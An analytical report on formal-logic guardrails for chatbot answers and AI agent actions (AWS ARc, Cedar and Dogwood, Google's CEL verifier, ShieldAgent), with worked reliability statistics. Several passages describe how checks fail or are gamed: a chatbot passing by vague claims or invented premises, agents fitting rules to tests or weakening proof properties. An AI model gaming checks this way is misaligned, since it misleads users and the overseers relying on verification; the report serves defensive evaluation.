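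AWS's advice on "no translation" also needs care. AWS describes this finding as a sign that the text is off topic and suggests serving the answer without a check, but it can also mean that the policy model lacks a variable. If the extraction missed the handbook's rule on sabbaticals, the chatbot's answers about sabbaticals could reach employees unchecked.

An answer with several claims can produce several findings, and AWS recommends acting on the worst. Its sample code ranks "no translation" as less severe than "valid". Suppose the chatbot writes "You have 20 days of paid leave, and your bonus will not be affected", and the policy model has no variable for bonuses. The claim about leave is valid and the claim about the bonus has no translation, so the code reports "valid" for the whole answer. A company that copies this code should add a separate result for answers that the software checked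 only in part.

### Rewriting answers with the solver's feedback

When an answer is invalid or satisfiable, the application can send it back to the chatbot's language model with the finding and ask for a new version. For the park question, the scenario with credits could lead to this reply: "Without credits you are 35 cents short. If you buy 15 credits for $9, your total is $35.34 and you can enter." The Answer Verifier then checks the new version.

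An and colleagues tested this loop on policies from six businesses, after people had reviewed the policy models. At first, 9% of the chatbot's answers were valid. After three rounds of rewriting, 46% were. Success depended heavily on the first finding:

| First finding | Valid within five rounds | Average rounds when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% | 2.40 |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% | 1.45 |
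| No translation | 40.0% | 2.33 |
| Ambiguous translation | 24.6% | 1.71 |
| Impossible | 0% | None |

Most of the improvement came from satisfiable answers, because the scenarios show the chatbot which condition it left out. Rewriting an answer can't remove a contradiction between two rules or supply a missing variable, so those cases need changes to the policy model.

An and colleagues used ARc itself to determine which rewritten answers were valid, and they don't report whether people found the answers correct or useful. A chatbot can pass the check by adding a condition that the user needs, but it can also pass by making a weaker claim, such as "If you are eligible for leave, you are eligible for leave," which is true under any policy. ARc attaches a warning to statements like this, but not to other correct answers that avoid the question. The application should therefore check that the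 rewritten answer still addresses the user's question.

In a second experiment, An and colleagues compared ARc's feedback with feedback from methods that use language models as judges. They used ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, where the answers often hold only under certain conditions. Nobody had reviewed the policy models this time. ARc approved 10.5% of the original answers and 23.6% after up to ten rounds of feedback. A panel of three model judges approved 23.8% at first and 77.6% at the end, and three other judging methods each ended up approving more than 99%.

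Each method graded answers that had been rewritten to satisfy it, so high approval rates are weak evidence that the answers were correct. Human annotators had marked 14 questions as impossible to answer from the document, and these provide a better comparison. ARc approved the final answer to one of them, the panel of judges approved nine, and the other three methods approved all 14.

AWS recommends a limit of two to five rounds. In its flowchart, the system then returns the best version with a warning, but in its table of actions AWS advises blocking an answer that is still invalid. Blocking is better, because the solver has shown that the answer contradicts the policy and some users won't read the warning.

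### Statements outside the policy's vocabulary

A "valid" finding covers only the translated text, so an answer can pass even if its most important word went unchecked. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy accepts late homework with a doctor's note and has no variable for whether the note is genuine, the software may translate the sentence as having a doctor's note and approve the claim.

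AWS says "fake doctor's note" will probably appear in the finding's list of untranslated premises. The application should check this list before it returns an answer marked valid. It could send any answer with an untranslated premise to a person, or have a language model judge whether the untranslated words matter and label the answer accordingly. Neither approach works if the translator drops "fake" and lists nothing as untranslated.

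### Premises the chatbot invented

An answer can also be valid because the chatbot assumed a fact that nobody gave it. Suppose an employee asks about parental leave and says she has worked at the company for eighteen months, but doesn't mention her hours. The chatbot replies, "Since you work full time, you are eligible." The translation correctly lists *full_time* as a premise, the rules entail the claim, and the verdict is "valid". If she works part time, the verified answer doesn't apply to her.

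*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks facts before a solver can use them. The language model proposes facts, and a gate admits only those the source text supports. The gate also rejects any fact that the rules are supposed to establish, which prevents the model from writing the desired conclusion into the premises. In the leave example, the model could propose *full_time* and *months*, but not *eligible*, because only Rule 1 can make someone eligible. The system translates each question twice and gives no answer if the results disagree.

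To measure what the source check adds, Li and colleagues took pairs of translations from ContractNLI that agreed, then had a language model compare the facts behind each answer with the contract:

| Language model | Wrong answers before the check | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 252 | 63 | 51 |
| Seed | 128 | 8 | 14 |

With DeepSeek, the check caught a quarter of the wrong answers, but 189 still passed. With Seed, it withheld more correct answers than wrong ones. A language model does the checking, so it can misread a contract in the same way as the model that proposed the fact.

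Results were better on 240 legal questions requiring two to four steps of reasoning. The system answered 233, all correctly, and left seven unanswered. A solver without the extra controls got 237 right. Li and colleagues conclude that the solver accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, while the gate mainly reduces wrong answers by leaving more questions unanswered. In these runs, the prompt told the model which kinds of facts it could propose. The researchers tested the gate that enforces this limit only afterward, on recorded answers.

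A leave guardrail can do a simpler check, because most of the premises are facts about one employee. The application can look up her hours in the personnel records or, if it has no access to them, ask "Do you work full time?" before it treats the answer as checked. The rewriting loop makes this check more important, because a chatbot that has been told only full-time employees qualify can make its next answer valid by assuming the user works full time.

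### When the translators make the same mistake

Comparing translations works best when the language models make different mistakes. ARc's translators all receive the same variable descriptions, so they share at least one source of error. If the description of *isFullTime* sets the weekly hours too high, all three models may classify a full-time employee as part-time, and the incorrect translation would then have a confidence of 3/3.

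Li and colleagues prove a limit on what voting can achieve in such cases. Suppose that on a share *β* of questions the model tends to make the same mistake each time, and that on the rest it is usually right. If the system runs *k* times and serves the majority answer, the probability of a wrong answer, err(*k*), satisfies

*β*(1 − e^(−2*k*(1/2 − *σ*)²)) ≤ err(*k*) ≤ *β* + e^(−2*kδ*²).

The chance that a run avoids the shared mistake is at most *σ*, which is below one half. On the other questions, each run is right with probability at least 1/2 + *δ*. Both exponential terms shrink toward zero as *k* grows, so the error rate approaches *β*. If runs share a mistake on 3% of questions, more votes bring the error rate toward 3% but not below it.

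ARc's requirement that all translations agree is stricter than a majority vote, but it helps only a little if translators often make the same mistake. If each of three translators independently has a 90% chance of making it, all three will make it 73% of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models' errors are correlated, more strongly when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. A company that builds its own checker should therefore use language models from different developers as translators, though the most accurate ones may still make correlated errors.

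In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which. Models probably give the same wrong answer more often on multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong options, than when they write formulas.

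### Training a smaller model to translate

Better translations would reduce all of these problems, and smaller translators would make the checks faster. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, train a small language model on translations from a large one. The method has four steps:

1. A large model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, translates each text ten times.
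2. Z3 sorts the translations into groups with the same meaning.
3. Software selects a translation to learn from, using a method that depends on how much the ten disagree.
4. The small model, Qwen2.5-7B, trains on the selected translations.

The measure of disagreement is entropy,

SE = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability of group *i*. If all ten translations mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly into two groups, it is log 2, or about 0.69. When entropy is low, the software takes a translation from the largest group. When it is moderate, the large model chooses between the two largest groups. When it is high, the software either combines the two leading translations or leaves the text out of the training data.

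Hou and colleagues tested the result on FOLIO, counting a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula:

| Model | Correct on one attempt | At least one correct in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 15.6% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger model | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after ordinary distillation | 39.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after the new method | 44.1% | 55.2% |

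Most of the improvement came from simply training on the large model's translations. Sorting them by disagreement added about four points on a single attempt. The small model took a median of 4.0 seconds per translation, compared with 16.7 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The paper gives no accuracy score for Claude on this test, so it isn't clear how much accuracy a company would lose by using the faster model.

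These percentages are a poor guide to how well ARc would do on questions about leave. FOLIO contains many statements that use "every" and "some", which ARc's formulas leave out. Also, a translation that isn't exactly equivalent can still lead to the right verdict.

In a separate comparison, the paper also tests whether the largest group of matching translations is usually right. A randomly chosen translation from the trained model was correct 24.1% of the time, and one from the largest group was correct 25.9% of the time. These percentages fit a test of 108 problems, in which case the difference would be two problems. One of the two largest groups contained a correct translation 30.6% of the time, nearly as often as the full set of ten attempts did. So on difficult sentences, agreement among one model's attempts is weak evidence that a translation is right.

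The training method can also pass on mistakes. If Claude mistranslates a sentence the same way ten times, the entropy is 0 and the mistake becomes training data. A company that replaced three different translators with three copies of the small model would probably see more agreement, but that agreement would be weaker evidence that a translation is correct.

### Delays and checks that never run

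The three translations and the comparison take an average of 5 to 15 seconds for each question and answer, according to An and colleagues. An answer that needs three rewrites goes through four checks, which take 20 to 60 seconds at that rate, plus the time to write the new versions. AWS notes that policies with more variables take longer, and that the service can check only complete answers. The chatbot therefore can't show its words as it writes them, as many chatbots do, unless the company is willing to show unchecked text.

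AWS charges for every check, whatever the result, and suggests reusing stored results for identical or similar questions. Reusing them for similar questions is risky, because "I have worked here for eleven months" and "I have worked here for twelve months" are nearly identical sentences with different answers. It is safer to look up stored results by the translated premises, the translated claim and the policy version, though this saves only the solver's work, because each question must still be translated.

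The service reports its findings but doesn't block anything. If a developer attaches the policy to a chatbot but writes no code to act on the findings, an answer that the solver has refuted will still reach the user.

A check can also fail to run without producing an error. AWS offers two functions that generate an answer and apply the guardrail in one request, and both require the developer to mark the text for checking. If the marks are missing, the request succeeds and the other filters run, but the logical check doesn't. The only sign is that a counter in the response, `automatedReasoningPolicyUnits`, is 0. The application should treat any answer with that value as unchecked. A company can test for this before launch by sending an answer it knows is wrong, such as 25 days of leave for a full-time employee with eighteen months of service, and confirming that the application doesn't display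 it.

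## Checking the actions of AI agents and the rules that permit them

An AI agent is a language model that can act through other software, for example by moving money or canceling an order. It acts by writing tool calls, each of which names a function and fills in its arguments. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses the example of a bank's customer service agent, which might reverse a disputed charge with a call like this:

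`issue_refund(account: "A17", charge_id: "C204", amount: 600)`

Checking this call takes less translation than checking a sentence. The amount is already a number in a labeled field, so no language model has to assign it to a variable. But the rules still have to match what the bank meant. Its policy allows refunds of "$2,500 or less", which AWS's software turns into `context.input.amount <= 2500`. If the refund tool takes amounts in cents, this rule blocks every refund above $25.

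The values in the call also have to be true. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes an online shop whose agent may give bulk discounts to Platinum customers who order at least 50 items, except on limited-edition and seasonal products. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the language model can't change, but the model fills in the quantity and the product types. If it mislabels a limited-edition product, the rule permits a discount the shop doesn't offer. The shop can prevent this by taking the product type from its catalog.

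A tool call also needs a definite decision, because an action either happens or doesn't, whereas a check can leave a chatbot's answer undecided ("satisfiable"). Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access rules, refuses every request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it. A forgotten permission therefore blocks legitimate work, and staff will complain, but a permission that is too broad may go unnoticed until the agent makes a call it should not have made.

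### One request or every request

To test a proposed action, a policy engine inserts the values from the call into the rules and calculates the result. It doesn't need a solver, because every value is known. Two of the bank's rules apply to the $600 refund of charge C204. The first allows refunds only between 9:00 and 17:00 UTC and only up to $2,500. The second requires that, for any refund above $500, a supervisor has approved that charge within the last 30 minutes. Suppose the agent makes the call at 10:00, and a supervisor approved a different charge ten minutes earlier. The time and the amount are within the limits, but the engine refuses the call because there is no approval for C204.

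That decision applies to one refund. Suppose the bank also wants to be sure that no request from outside the customer service department can ever lead to a refund. A million correct decisions would not establish this, because the next request might be the first to meet some badly written permission. A solver can settle the question by treating the department, the amount, the time and everything else as unknown. It looks for a request that satisfies

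*department* ≠ customer_service ∧ *permitted*,

where the rules determine *permitted*. If no such request exists, the property holds for every request that the rules can describe.

The bank needs both. The proof doesn't stop any calls, and the engine applies a bad rule as reliably as a good one.

### Google's verifier for the Common Expression Language

The Common Expression Language (CEL) is a small language for writing conditions that other programs evaluate, often as part of a security policy. Google limited what CEL can express so that evaluation stays fast. On August 18, 2026, Google released a framework that translates CEL rules into formulas and uses Z3 to prove properties of the rules.

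Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) justifies the framework by pointing to rules that AI agents write, revise and deploy themselves. Programmers usually check a rule with unit tests, each of which compares the rule's result on one chosen input with the expected result. Tests can't cover the unlimited number of possible inputs, and an agent may fit its rule to the existing tests, so that the rule passes all of them but fails on other inputs.

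One of Google's examples concerns ports, the numbers that direct network traffic to the right program on a computer. An engineer assumes that every request uses either a low port or a high one, and writes

`request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80`

where `||` means "or". The property to prove is validity, which means that the condition is true for every possible input. Z3 looks for a port that makes it false. Such a port must be at most 1024 and also greater than 80, and the verifier reports "Violated" with the counterexample `request.port = 81`. Any of the 944 ports from 81 to 1024 would have served. Unit tests with ports 22, 80 and 8080 would all have passed. A test with port 443, which encrypted web traffic uses, would have failed, so a careful tester might have found the gap, but the solver finds it whether or not anyone thinks of port 443.

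The counterexample doesn't show whether to change the rule or the property. If the company wants ports 81 to 1024 closed, the rule is right and the engineer asked for the wrong property. Google's description of the example also calls low ports "under 80", while the expression includes port 80. The verifier can't detect this mismatch, because it receives only the expression.

The framework can also test whether two versions of a rule are equivalent. The original rule in another example allows ports 80 and 443 in production, the systems that customers use. An agent shortens it to

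`is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`

where `&&` means "and". CEL applies "and" before "or", so the shortened rule allows port 443 everywhere. The verifier returns a case outside production with port 443. Putting parentheses around the two ports restores the original meaning, and the result changes to "Verified".

A third kind of check covers a whole set of rules. Google's example decides whether to admit a workload, a program that someone wants to run on the company's systems:

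1. If the workload is privileged and intended for production, admit it.
2. Otherwise, if the requester is an administrator or has approval, admit it.
3. Otherwise, refuse it.

The author states the property in two parts. The `assume` part describes the requests it covers, here unapproved requests from people who aren't administrators. The `assert` part gives the required result, which is refusal. The verifier finds a counterexample, an unapproved request for a privileged production workload from someone who belongs to no group. Rule 1 admits it before the engine checks for approval. The bank's property about departments would have the same form, assuming that the department isn't customer service and asserting that the result is refusal.

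A reported violation means that a rule and a property don't match, but the property itself can be wrong. Google's promise that every reported violation is a "100% real, reproducible bug" is therefore reasonable only as a claim about the mismatch. CNCF TAG Security's *Formal Verification for Policy Configurations* distinguishes verification, which establishes that a policy does what its author intended, from validation, which checks whether the intention was right and depends on testing and review.

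If a possible violation depends on a custom function that the framework can't translate, the result is "Inconclusive", which by Google's design doesn't stop an automated release. A company should treat such a change as unproved and have someone review it. The framework also limits how deeply it searches nested data, so a proof about lists within lists may hold only up to the configured depth.

If no request can meet the assumptions, every assertion is provable, just as contradictory premises make every answer "valid", so the author should confirm that at least one request meets them. The agent that writes the rules should also not be allowed to edit the properties, since weakening a property is an easy way to get a proof.

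### Cedar rules from English sentences

AWS made its own service for agent rules generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools tests every call against Cedar rules. Administrators can write the rules in English. In an example from AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, one sentence lets a user named "refund-agent" process refunds of less than $500. In Cedar, the principal is whoever makes the request. The central condition of the resulting rule is

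`principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" && context.input.amount < 500`

A language model writes the Cedar rule, and two checks follow. One compares the rule with a list of the available tools and their arguments, so a rule about a tool that doesn't exist fails. The other translates the rule into a formula and uses automated reasoning to look for logical errors. AWS gives examples of what this analysis catches:

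| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible condition | The customer's tier is Gold and also Platinum | The rule never permits anything |
| Condition that is always true | The quantity is at least 100, or less than 100, or the customer is Platinum | The rule permits every bulk discount |
| Conflicting rules | One rule permits Gold customers' refunds under $100, and another forbids their refunds under $500 | Gold customers get no refunds |

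Like other tests that don't use the original text, these checks miss ordinary mistakes, such as a limit of $5,000 instead of $500. The wording of the English sentence can also cause mistakes. AWS warns that "Allow when A or B and C" can lead to the same grouping error as the port rule, and recommends adding parentheses.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) goes further by fixing what the policy must do before a language model writes it. In its example, a musician shares an album through an app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. The system turns each sentence into a small condition and shows it in plain English, beside the original sentence, to a reviewer, who can be a person or a language model. From the approved conditions, software calculates two kinds of limits. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must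 permit, such as a band member downloading a track that isn't under embargo. A ceiling is the most that the policy may permit. The language model then writes the full policy, and a solver tests it against these limits. If the policy fails, the model receives an example of a request that the policy handled wrongly and tries again, but it cannot change the limits.

On 200 cases with independently prepared reference policies, the result was equivalent to the reference in 178. The same model writing the policy directly managed 132. A second test used requests drawn from written requirements in healthcare, education and conference management:

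| | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the test | 316 | 316 |
| Requests the generated vocabulary could express | 270 | 253 |
| Of those, decided correctly | 268 | 109 |

Most of AutoCedar's failures in this test came from missing vocabulary rather than wrong decisions. A complete vocabulary can still be wrong. If the system records "band member" as a person's role, a member of any band can download the album. Linking the album to its own band, and that band to its members, restricts downloads to members of that band. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can detect the error in the role-based version, so the reviewer has to catch it when approving the vocabulary. In their run of this example, a language model did the reviewing, so the result doesn't show how often a person would notice the error.

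### Rules about what happened earlier

Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so it can't express a rule like "no transfer unless the caller's identity was verified in the last 15 minutes". In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to the agent's earlier calls and their results. In Dogwood, the identity rule searches the session's history for a successful verification of the same account. A language model can also translate English into Dogwood.

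These rules can be ambiguous in new ways. One of the bank's rules blocks a transfer if the total "transferred" in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. "Transferred" could refer to transfers the agent attempted or only to those that went through. AWS's software used the first meaning, which is safer for a cap because a total of completed transfers would leave out any still in progress. AWS advises rule authors to state whether they mean attempted or completed actions, give a time window, and specify whether a limit applies per caller or per account.

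The software puts sentences that it can't turn into rules in a separate list. For example, "Act in the customer's best financial interest" doesn't describe a condition on any call. Dogwood also has no calendar of bank holidays, and it can't enforce a daily limit across several sessions because it has access only to the current one. The policy's owner should read this list as carefully as the rules, since the gateway won't enforce anything on it.

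Cedar's automated analysis doesn't support conditions that refer to past events, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). A bank that adds the identity rule can still test each transfer against it but can no longer use Cedar's tools to prove properties of the whole rule set. Logic does allow such proofs. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) write history-dependent security rules in Lean and prove that the rules satisfy properties covering sequences of any length. Their system wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on another.

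A rule about past events is only as reliable as the record of those events. According to InfoQ, Dogwood users have to supply trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, among other things. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that the value of such checks depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rule language can express. For example, a rule can't require approval for a particular charge if the log doesn't record which charge a supervisor approved.

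### Systems that enforce rules on agents

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, built a guardrail that extracts rules from policy documents and groups them by the action they govern. Before an agent acts, language models and other tools decide whether each condition in the relevant rules is true, and a program then tests the rules. Up to this point the method resembles the other systems in this section. But each rule also has a weight that the system learned from labeled examples, and the final decision compares two probabilities:

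permit the action if *P*(action) − *P*(no action) ≥ *ε*.

Here *P* is higher when the situation satisfies more of the heavily weighted rules, and *ε* is a threshold that the user sets. Chen and colleagues gave the rules weights because some extracted rules may be wrong, and treating every rule as absolute would block too many safe actions, so an action can break a rule and still go ahead. The decision is an estimate, although part of the procedure uses formal methods.

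They tested it on recorded runs of web agents, some of which attacks had pushed into breaking the rules. The figures below are averages over the two kinds of attack in the test:

| Method | Correct decisions | Safe runs flagged | Broken rules identified | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 77.7 |
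| GuardAgent, an earlier system | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 32.5 |

The paper's headline improvement of 11.3% matches the relative gain over checking one rule at a time. ShieldAgent leads GuardAgent by about eight percentage points. When ShieldAgent supervised a live agent, the share of completed tasks that complied with policy rose in all six web environments, but in GitLab, the weakest of them, it rose only from 22.8% to 50.7%. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the comparison provides little evidence about current model judges.

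*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* tested Cedar rules that came mainly from an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. The paper replayed 300 recorded runs of ordinary tasks against these rules, which blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. It treats this as evidence of broad coverage, but a rule that refused every change would get the same score. One of the two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity before a change, and the other required confirmation. The recorded agents had probably never been told to do either. The test therefore shows that the rules can stop actions, but not that an agent could do useful work under them.

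A system can also check an agent's plan before any of it runs. In *Soteria* (2026), a language model writes the plan, and an automated verifier called Dafny tests every tool call in it. For each call, the verifier has to prove

what earlier steps established ∧ the branch condition ⇒ the tool's precondition.

Suppose a plan cancels a reservation after looking it up and calculating how many hours have passed. The proof must show that, on every path to the cancellation, the results of the lookup and the calculation meet the conditions for canceling. The proof covers every branch of this one plan, which is more than a single action but less than every request the rules allow. It relies on the description of what each tool returns, so a lookup that returns outdated data can still lead to a wrong cancellation.

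### What a reviewer without formal training can judge

An example in AWS's own article gives good reason to doubt its claim that auditors without a technical background can understand Cedar rules. A shop's original rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. Someone changes the exception to "unless they include limited-edition products and the quantity exceeds 200". The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but the rule now also permits discounts on orders of 50 to 200 items that include limited-edition products.

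A reviewer can judge the change without reading either version if the software shows her what it newly permits. The solver looks for a request that satisfies

*new rule permits* ∧ ¬(*old rule permits*).

Both versions require at least 50 items for the bulk discount. The old one excludes every limited-edition order, and the new one excludes them only above 200 items, so the two differ only on limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items. AWS gives an order of 73 as an example. The assistant can ask the reviewer, "Should a customer who orders 73 limited-edition items get the bulk discount?" and then ask about orders of 200 and 201 to confirm the new limit. Someone who runs the shop's promotions can answer these questions.

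AWS's summary table labels this change only "More permissive", so the reviewer can't tell from the table what changed. She needs to see the concrete order. The assistant should also run the query in reverse, as it should after any repair to a policy model, because customers who lose a discount will complain.

Comparing two versions of a policy can't reveal an error that both share. If the shop never intended discounts on gift cards and neither version excludes them, no gift card order will appear among the differences. The first version therefore needs a full review with scenarios, and comparisons can save work only after that.

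Permissions that software derives from a single instruction, such as "book me a flight to Denver", are hard for users to review even the first time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) considers how users could confirm, without reading policy code, that a derived permission matches what they meant. They could read a plain-language summary of each permission and approve or narrow it, which takes effort, or choose from pre-approved permissions, which is less flexible. Researchers could also try to give natural-language permissions a formal meaning of their own. None of these approaches yet guarantees that the permission matches the user's intent.

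## Measuring reliability and judging a published figure

Every answer a guardrail checks falls into one of four groups: correct and approved, correct and not approved, wrong and approved, or wrong and not approved. Reliability percentages come from dividing some of these counts by others, so the same test can yield 99%, 42% or 15%, depending on which counts are used.

An and colleagues published all four counts for ARc. Their test, ConditionalQA-logic, contains 563 answers to questions about policy documents. They checked each answer three times, which makes 1,689 decisions. At the strictest threshold, where all three translations have to agree, the counts were:

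| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 169 | 10 |
| Not approved | 962 | 548 |

"Wrong" includes answers that leave out a necessary condition. "Not approved" covers every finding other than "valid", such as an ambiguous translation.

### Five rates from four counts

| Rate | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness rate | One minus the share of all checked answers that were wrongly approved | 1 − 10 / 1,689 | 99.4% |
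| False-positive rate | Share of wrong answers that were approved | 10 / 558 | 1.8% |
| Precision | Share of approved answers that were correct | 169 / 179 | 94.4% |
| Recall | Share of correct answers that were approved | 169 / 1,131 | 14.9% |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that were right | 717 / 1,689 | 42.4% |

The soundness rate in the paper's abstract is high mainly because ARc approved only 179 of 1,689 answers. The other 1,510 can't be wrong approvals, so they all raise the rate, even the 962 that ARc should have approved. A program that approved nothing would have a soundness rate of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, and they report recall beside it for that reason.

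LINC, the 2023 system that uses a theorem prover, had the highest soundness rate in the same test, at 99.9%. But it failed to formalize the text in 696 of the 1,689 cases, and the test counted each failure as an answer not approved. LINC approved only 76 answers, one of which was wrong.

An employee who sees "valid" beside an answer needs to know the precision, which is the share of "valid" verdicts that are correct. About one "valid" verdict in 18 was wrong. That is much less reassuring than 99.4%, although both figures are calculated from the same ten mistakes.

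Accuracy is misleading here too, but in the other direction. Two-thirds of the answers in the test were correct, so a program that approved everything would stop no wrong answers and still be 67% accurate, well above ARc's 42%.

### How certain the figures are

The rate is imprecise because it is based on only ten wrong approvals. If someone repeated the test with similar questions, anywhere from about 3% to 10% of approvals could plausibly be wrong.

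Even that range is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the 179 approvals were independent. If every answer got the same verdict in all three runs, the approvals would cover about 60 different answers, and the range would widen to roughly 2% to 14%. The questions also come from 59 documents, and one faulty rule can cause errors on several answers about the same document.

The soundness rate has the same problem. If we count each of the 563 answers once, the data are consistent with a true rate from about 98.4% to 99.8%. An and colleagues aimed for at least 99%, which ARc may or may not have reached.

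### When fewer answers are correct

Precision also depends on how often the chatbot is right before anyone checks it. If *π* is the share of correct answers, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

Suppose a weaker chatbot gets only a third of its answers right, and ARc's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. Out of 1,000 answers, 333 are correct and ARc approves about 50 of them. It also approves about 12 of the 667 wrong ones. Precision falls to about 81%, so nearly one approval in five is wrong. The soundness rate hardly reacts:

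| Share of answers that are correct | Precision | Soundness rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| 67% (as in the test) | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| 33% | 81% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 48% | 98.4% |

If every answer were wrong, every approval would be too, and the soundness rate would still be 98.2%.

These projections are rough, because a chatbot that makes more mistakes probably also makes different kinds of mistakes, and some kinds are easier to catch than others. But a company can't apply a vendor's precision figure to its own chatbot without knowing how many of the vendor's test answers were correct.

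### Looser thresholds and model judges

An and colleagues ran ARc with weaker requirements, and ran other methods, including several language model judges, on the same answers. SelfCheckGPT checks whether a language model's responses to the same question are consistent with one another.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Soundness rate | Precision | Recall |
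|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three model judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| One model judge | 400 | 35 | 97.9% | 92.0% | 35.4% |
| One model judge with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
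| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |

Requiring three matching translations instead of one removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 correct ones. About one in ten of the removed approvals was wrong, compared with one in 13 of all approvals from a single translation. Checking for agreement among translators therefore identifies wrong approvals only slightly better than chance, at least with these documents.

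The values in the precision column are nearly the same. ARc's best setting is two percentage points above the panel of judges, and with so few errors that difference could easily be due to chance. ARc makes a third as many wrong approvals as the panel, but it also makes fewer than half as many approvals overall.

Much of ARc's advantage comes from approving fewer answers. The single judge with extended reasoning approved 671. If a program discarded those approvals at random until only 179 were left, the same number as ARc approved, about 13 of them would be wrong, which is hardly distinguishable from ARc's ten. Soundness would be 99.2%, which meets the 99% target, and recall would be 14.7%.

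ARc compares better when more of the answers are wrong. If only a third are correct, its projected precision is 81%, compared with about 75% for both the panel and the extended-reasoning judge. The single judges in the table ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and a current model might do better, but ARc's translators would also benefit from newer models.

In another experiment on 1,566 decisions, An and colleagues replaced the policy document given to a panel of judges with the rules ARc's software had extracted. Wrong approvals fell from 26 to 18, and correct approvals fell from 304 to 259. The judges became more cautious even though they used no solver, so some of ARc's caution may also come from its extracted rules.

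### Why the designers prefer few approvals

According to An and colleagues, AWS's customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day, and they want to know how likely any given request is to be wrongly approved. The soundness rate measures this. A chatbot that wrongly tells people they qualify for a loan at 0% interest can harm many people. An answer that fails the check can still be rewritten or passed to a customer service agent, so An and colleagues say that low recall increases deferrals but not failures.

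However, many deferred answers are correct. At the rates in the test, a service with 10,000 answers a day would approve about 1,000 correct ones and 59 wrong ones. It would defer about 8,940, including about 5,700 correct ones.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong approval is than handling one more answer by hand. This comparison assumes, for simplicity, that staff handle every unapproved answer and make no mistakes. On the published counts, ARc beats the extended-reasoning judge if a wrong approval is more than about 13 times as bad as handling an answer by hand. But if it is more than about 18 times as bad, the company does better to have staff handle every answer, because ARc spares them only about 18 answers for each wrong one it approves. Many mistakes about loans or medical treatment are surely worse than that. For such uses a company needs higher precision,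 even if the soundness rate is already high.

No one had reviewed the policy models in this test, and review may considerably change the balance between soundness and recall. In the Ryanair case study, review raised soundness from 96.8% to 100% and recall from 25% to 45.5%. But the reviewed model approved only 20 answers, so the true share of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 17%.

The same case study shows why published rates are worth recalculating from the counts. An and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 8.7% before the review, but two of the 18 wrong answers were approved, which is 11.1%.

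### How the test answers got their labels

An and colleagues considered FOLIO, ProofWriter and a similar collection, but those test logical inference, and the researchers wanted answers that have to comply with a document. They chose ConditionalQA, which supplied 377 correct answers, many with conditions attached, and the 14 unanswerable questions. The researchers made the other 172 items by altering correct answers mechanically:

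| Label | How the researchers made the answer | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Turned yes into no, or no into yes, and kept the conditions | 112 |
| Satisfiable | Removed the conditions | 56 |
| Impossible | Merged yes and no under the same conditions | 4 |

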